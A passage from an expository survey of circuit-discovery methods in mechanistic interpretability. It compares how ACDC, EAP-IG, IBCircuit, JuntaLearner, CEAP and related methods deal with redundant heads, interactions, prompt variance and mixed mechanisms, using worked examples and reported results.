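A correct circuit contains both heads, but none of the three methods found both. ACDC removed the first connection it tested and kept the second, as it did in the earlier example of two redundant edges. Subnetwork probing also kept only one head, along with several nodes that do nothing. HISP kept neither, because the gradient is zero when both heads output 1. More data would not have helped, since the model has only one prompt and no randomness.

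EAP relies on the same gradient, so it would also miss both connections. EAP-IG should work better here because it averages gradients over blends of the prompts, and blending changes both heads at once. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each connection gets a score of about 0.5 in size and EAP-IG finds the pair.

An AND gate causes the opposite problem. Suppose the MLP computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only when both heads are active. Removing either head then costs the full output, and removing the second costs nothing more:

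| Gate | Drop from removing x | Drop from removing y | Sum | Drop from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The sum of the single effects is too low for the OR gate and too high for the AND gate, so no general correction factor could fix both.

The joint effect of three edges depends on three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one interaction among all three. The 26 heads in the known IOI circuit have 26 single effects and 67,108,837 possible interactions. Most of these interactions may be close to zero, but the single effects are not enough to identify the ones that aren't.

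### Training all the gates together

One response is to choose all the components together instead of testing each separately. Learned-mask methods, such as subnetwork probing, train a gate between 0 and 1 for every node or edge, then round the gates or keep the components with the largest ones.

Subnetwork probing originally scaled a model's weights towards zero and trained a probe to extract linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues dropped the probe and adapted the gates to use corrupted activations. Each new circuit size requires another training run, and for one task they used 32 values of the penalty strength λ, from 0.01 to 250.

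Uniform gradient sampling trains a probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. During training, it sets many of the gates to random values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the other gates fixed, the average gradient for a gate over that range equals the effect of moving it from fully shut to fully open. Since the other gates also vary, the method tests each edge in many contexts. In the OR gate, the gradient for x is 1 whenever x + y is below 1. This happens half the time if both are random, so each connection would have an average gradient of 0.5 instead of 0.

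Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace the corrupted activations with random noise. If h is a head's output and ε is noise with the same mean and spread as that head's outputs across the batch, the head sends on

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

Here λ is the gate, not a penalty strength. For edges, the method applies the same formula to each term in a node's input. Training minimises the KL divergence between the full model and the noisy one, plus a penalty on the information that gets through the gates. The circuit is the k components with the largest gates.

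On IOI, removing the KL term from the training objective made IBCircuit much worse at recovering the known heads, and removing the information penalty made it slightly worse. With both terms, IBCircuit recovered the known heads better than ACDC, subnetwork probing and attribution patching on IOI, but ACDC did better on Greater-Than. When selecting edges instead of heads, IBCircuit outperformed ACDC and EAP on both tasks. Bian and colleagues tested the finished circuits with corrupted activations, so the gates also worked with a kind of replacement not used in training.

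A gate value of 0.9 means that nine-tenths of the clean signal gets through the edge while all the other gates have their trained values. It doesn't predict the effect of patching the edge, whereas a score of 0.9 predicts that patching will change the output by 0.9, in the output measure's units. Raising the penalty would lower the gate value, even though the model and the edge's effect in it stay the same.

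Gate values also need not be unique. If the two heads of the OR gate have gates g₁ and g₂, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − g₁ − g₂), which equals 1 whenever the gates add up to at least 1. Settings of (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) all preserve the output, and a penalty on the sum of the gates would not distinguish between them. Two heads with identical roles can therefore end up with very different gates.

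Rounding the gates can then remove the behaviour that training preserved. If three interchangeable heads each have a gate of one-third, the output stays at 1, but rounding sets all three gates to 0. Subnetwork probing reduces this risk by penalising the probability that a gate is above zero, which discourages partly open gates. Keeping the k largest gates avoids an empty circuit, but the researcher still has to check that k is large enough.

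Training many gates together also makes it easier to construct a behaviour that the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues tested this by shuffling parts of a trained model's weights, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences. They then used each method to look for a subgraph of the shuffled model that matched the original model's output. All the methods did much worse than on the trained model, as they should. But subnetwork probing still made some progress towards matching the output, especially when it patched with zeros, and so did HISP when it patched with zeros. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that both methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

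### Scoring sets of attention heads

*Slaying the Hydra* also measures causal effects, but for sets of heads. The paper's method, JuntaLearner, accounts for self-repair, in which later heads compensate when a researcher patches an earlier one. It can hold some of these later heads, called witnesses, at their clean values to prevent this.

Let M be the set of heads to patch, W the set of witnesses and Y the logit difference. The effect of the set is

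effect(M, W) = Y(clean run) − Y(M corrupted, W held at clean values)

The paper's target quantity is the average of this effect over randomly drawn sets M and W. In GPT-2 small, the heads that normally copy the correct name on IOI had an effect of 0.14 when patched without witnesses, compared with 0.74 for their backups. Averaging over witnesses changed these figures to 1.16 and 0.60, ranking the main heads above their backups.

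Measuring every possible set would take far too long, so JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth trying:

1. Give every head the same starting value.
2. Add random noise to the values and select the k heads with the highest totals. Do this several times to get several sets.
3. Patch each set on a batch of prompts and measure its effect.
4. Use the gradient of the average effect to raise the values of heads that make it larger.
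5. When the leading heads stop changing or the steps for this size run out, move to a smaller k.

For GPT-2 small, the set size k decreases from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and smaller sets help separate the important heads in a set from the rest.

JuntaLearner ranks heads by adding up the gradients recorded for each head during training. It normalises the gradients at every step and limits how much any one step can contribute, so a head can't rank highly just because it once appeared in a very effective set. The final values would make a poor ranking because the training algorithm rescales each head's updates, which removes much of the information about effect size.

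The paper compared the rankings on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, it measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched (removal), and how far this exceeds the average damage to other tasks (specificity). Each figure below averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, and higher is better:

| Ranking of heads | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
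|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact single-head patching, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores about the same as exact patching of single heads. Ranking the single-head effects by signed value instead of absolute value made a much bigger difference than accounting for interactions. The tuned results look better, but they come from the best of dozens of settings, chosen by the same measure the table reports, so some of the advantage probably comes from selection.

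The evidence for witnesses is also mixed. The standard setting for all three models holds no witnesses fixed. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered every measure on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but worsened removal and faithfulness. On every model and measure, starting with large sets did better than using single heads throughout, but each estimated difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

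JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task in Llama, compared with 97 minutes for exact single-head patching, because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of heads. On the smaller models it was two to eight times slower. It ranked only attention heads in these experiments, and there would be far more possible sets of edges.

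Interactions still matter, since the same paper shows that they reverse the order of the main and backup heads on IOI. But single-head effects, measured exactly and ranked with their signs, seem to provide most of the information needed for a ranking on these tasks. Interactions matter more for interpreting one component's low score.

### New prompts for the same task

An edge's score would depend on the prompts even if the edges didn't interact. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates the effect of drawing new prompts of the same kind from the effect of rewording the prompts.

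To study the first, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit for each and measured how much the circuits overlapped. They compared EAP-IG with their own method, CEAP, which changes how the gradients combine. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

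score = Σ_k gradient at step k × (activation at step k+1 − activation at step k)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, while CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. CEAP is right in this case because nearly all of the rise happened while the activation still affected the output.

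Across three tasks and four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Wu and colleagues also prove that when an output is the sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives a higher absolute score to the branch whose patching has the larger effect, which EAP-IG doesn't guarantee. Because branches that only add up don't interact, the proof doesn't cover cases like the OR gate.

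Rewording the prompts had a much larger effect. The researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which were written from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups. The researchers saw a similar dependence on templates for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

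Low overlap doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms, since different sets of edges can sometimes support the same behaviour. But the differences can matter in practice. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs when Wu and colleagues patched it on another. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Their evidence comes from small models and a few templates, so it supports the narrower conclusion that a circuit needs testing on wording the researcher did not use to find it.

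They also tested whether training models with mostly zero weights makes different templates share a circuit. Overlap between templates increased as the weights became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks increased by a similar amount, so the sparser models may simply have reused more of their parts for everything.

### Prompts with importance spread over many edges

A circuit of a given size can also capture much more of the total importance on one prompt than on another. Wu and colleagues measure this with the ratio of score mass inside the circuit to total score mass:

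R = (sum of |s_e| over edges in the circuit) / (sum of |s_e| over all edges)

Suppose a model has five edges and the circuit keeps the top two. The scores on two prompts might be:

| Prompt | Scores | Total | Mass in the top two | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Spread out | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.45 |

Both circuits have two edges, but the second leaves out more than half of the score mass. A list of each circuit's edges would not show this difference.

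In the experiments, importance was more spread out across edges on prompts where the model's behaviour was weak, meaning that its output differed little between the clean and corrupted versions. On prompts where the behaviour was stronger, the leading edges had much higher scores, while the scores of minor edges were little different. A circuit of fixed size therefore tended to have a lower R on the weak prompts, and a lower R was associated with worse faithfulness.

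Some faithfulness results on these prompts were extreme. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had a distance of 0.267 from perfect faithfulness, while a larger circuit had a distance of about 80. The researchers found these circuits for that prompt alone, so averaging over unsuitable prompts can't explain the result.

The main cause is that the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is close to zero on weak prompts. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap between the circuit and the full model without dividing, it was generally smaller on weak prompts than on strong ones. A circuit can therefore have a very poor faithfulness ratio on a prompt even when its output is close to the full model's.

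R helps explain why a circuit of fixed size leaves out relatively more on some prompts, but it doesn't measure the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers. Suppose one edge adds 5 to the logit difference, another subtracts 4, and the circuit contains only the first. Then R is 5/9, or about 0.56, but the circuit's logit difference is five times the full model's. The total also includes edges from every layer, so it counts a signal again each time the signal passes through another edge. R is most useful for comparing prompts under the same scoring method, or for checking whether a cutoff excludes many small contributions.

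### One average over several mechanisms

Averaging an edge's scores over prompts assumes that the model handles the prompts in roughly the same way. Suppose edge a scores 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, edge b scores 0 on the first half and 1 on the rest, and edge c scores 0.6 on every prompt. The averages are 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.6 for c, so c ranks first although it is not the most important edge on any prompt.

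Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when a dataset deliberately mixes two tasks. One was simple addition, and the other was entity binding, in which the model reads where several objects are and must name the one in a particular box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

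| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. It seems to contain parts of both mechanisms rather than a new one that the tasks share. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a dataset while containing several mechanisms, each of which works on only some of the prompts.

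This can also happen within what people regard as a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither direction for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

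The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is more ambiguous, because the harder variant may use everything the easier one does plus some extra steps. Edge overlap would not have distinguished these outcomes well. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs with no transfer.

To separate mechanisms before averaging, Rai and colleagues calculate edge scores for each prompt and group prompts with similar scores. For every prompt, they take the smallest set of edges that contains 99% of the score mass. They compress each set into 20 numbers, cluster the prompts with a standard algorithm, and find a circuit for each cluster.

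When the prompts came from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Clustering also largely separated the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, although the researchers had specified the number of groups. For four of these pairs, circuits from different clusters clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven when the prompts were split at random. For the other three pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split.

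The clusters therefore provide hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, but transfer tests are still needed to confirm them. Combining scores from several methods, as some MIB entries did, would not separate the mechanisms if each method averages over the same mixed prompts.

### Looking for what paraphrases share

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for what stays the same when the wording changes, instead of splitting the prompts into groups. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, calculates its scores without corrupted prompts. It uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, which describe how changing each weight would affect performance on the task.

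The researchers wrote 100 examples of each task, with five paraphrases per example, and averaged the gradients over the paraphrases. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, they used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the averaged gradients vary. They kept enough directions to account for 95% of the total. A component's score is then

score = consistency of its block × the component's share of the main directions

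A block is all the attention heads in one layer or that layer's MLP. To calculate consistency, the method scales each example's gradient to length 1, averages the scaled gradients and takes the length of the average. Consistency is 1 for two gradients in the same direction, 0.71 for two at right angles and 0 for two in opposite directions.

Wording affected some tasks much more than others. On one version of subject–verb agreement, the difference between the gradients of two paraphrases was 13% as large as the difference between the averaged gradients of two different examples. The figure was 57% on IOI and 81% on a task about the colours of objects, so a score from a single wording is riskier for those two tasks.

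In GPT-2 small, the method ranked attention heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks. On four of those tasks, it did better among the top ten heads. On IOI, its top ten heads and EAP-IG's all belonged to the known circuit. These tests still used corrupted prompts. They also measured how useful the rankings were, and a useful ranking can still change when the prompts are paraphrased.

Ranking heads only by how well their gradients agreed across examples did no better than random on four of the six tasks over most circuit sizes. A component can respond in the same way to every prompt and still have little effect on the answer.

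Rewarding consistency could also hide cases where different prompts rely on different mechanisms. If a block's gradients point in one direction for half of the prompts and in the opposite direction for the other half, its consistency is 0 even if it is essential to both groups. Spectral circuit analysis is therefore better at finding what a set of prompts has in common than at determining whether the set should be divided.

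### What repeated sampling could add

An edge's average score doesn't show how much its importance varies across prompts. Suppose edge a scores 0.1 on every prompt, while edge b scores 1 on a tenth of prompts and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.1. If a researcher draws 100 prompts and keeps edges that average at least 0.08, edge a is always in the circuit, but edge b is in it only about 79% of the time.

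The researcher could repeat the sampling and report each score with its standard error, which is zero for a and 0.03 for b, and each membership label with the share of samples in which the edge was selected. These figures would show which edges are close enough to the cutoff for a new sample to change the circuit.

With 1,000 prompts instead of 100, edge b would be in the circuit nearly every time. Its label would then look as reliable as edge a's, although b still matters on only a tenth of prompts. To see this difference, the researcher needs the scores for individual prompts. Attribution methods calculate these before averaging, so keeping them requires more storage but no extra runs of the model. The scores of all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 130 megabytes.

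The samples also need to include different templates. Four samples of the same sentence pattern may produce almost identical scores even if other ways of phrasing the task would produce different ones. Comparing the variation in scores within templates with the variation between them would show whether one average is reasonable or whether the prompts should have separate circuits.

In the OR gate, both single-head effects are zero however the prompts are resampled, so the researcher has to vary which other components are present. Head x has an effect of 0 when y is active and 1 when y is not. Reporting both values would show that x backs up y, while their average of 0.5 would not distinguish x from an independent head with a constant effect of 0.5.

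For ACDC, the equivalent is to repeat the search with different visiting orders. Each head in the OR gate would then appear in about half of the circuits. An edge whose effect is close to the threshold could also appear in about half of the circuits when the prompts vary, so the researcher should also record which edges appear together. Two unrelated edges that each appear in half of the circuits would appear together in about a quarter of them, but the two heads of the OR gate would never appear together.
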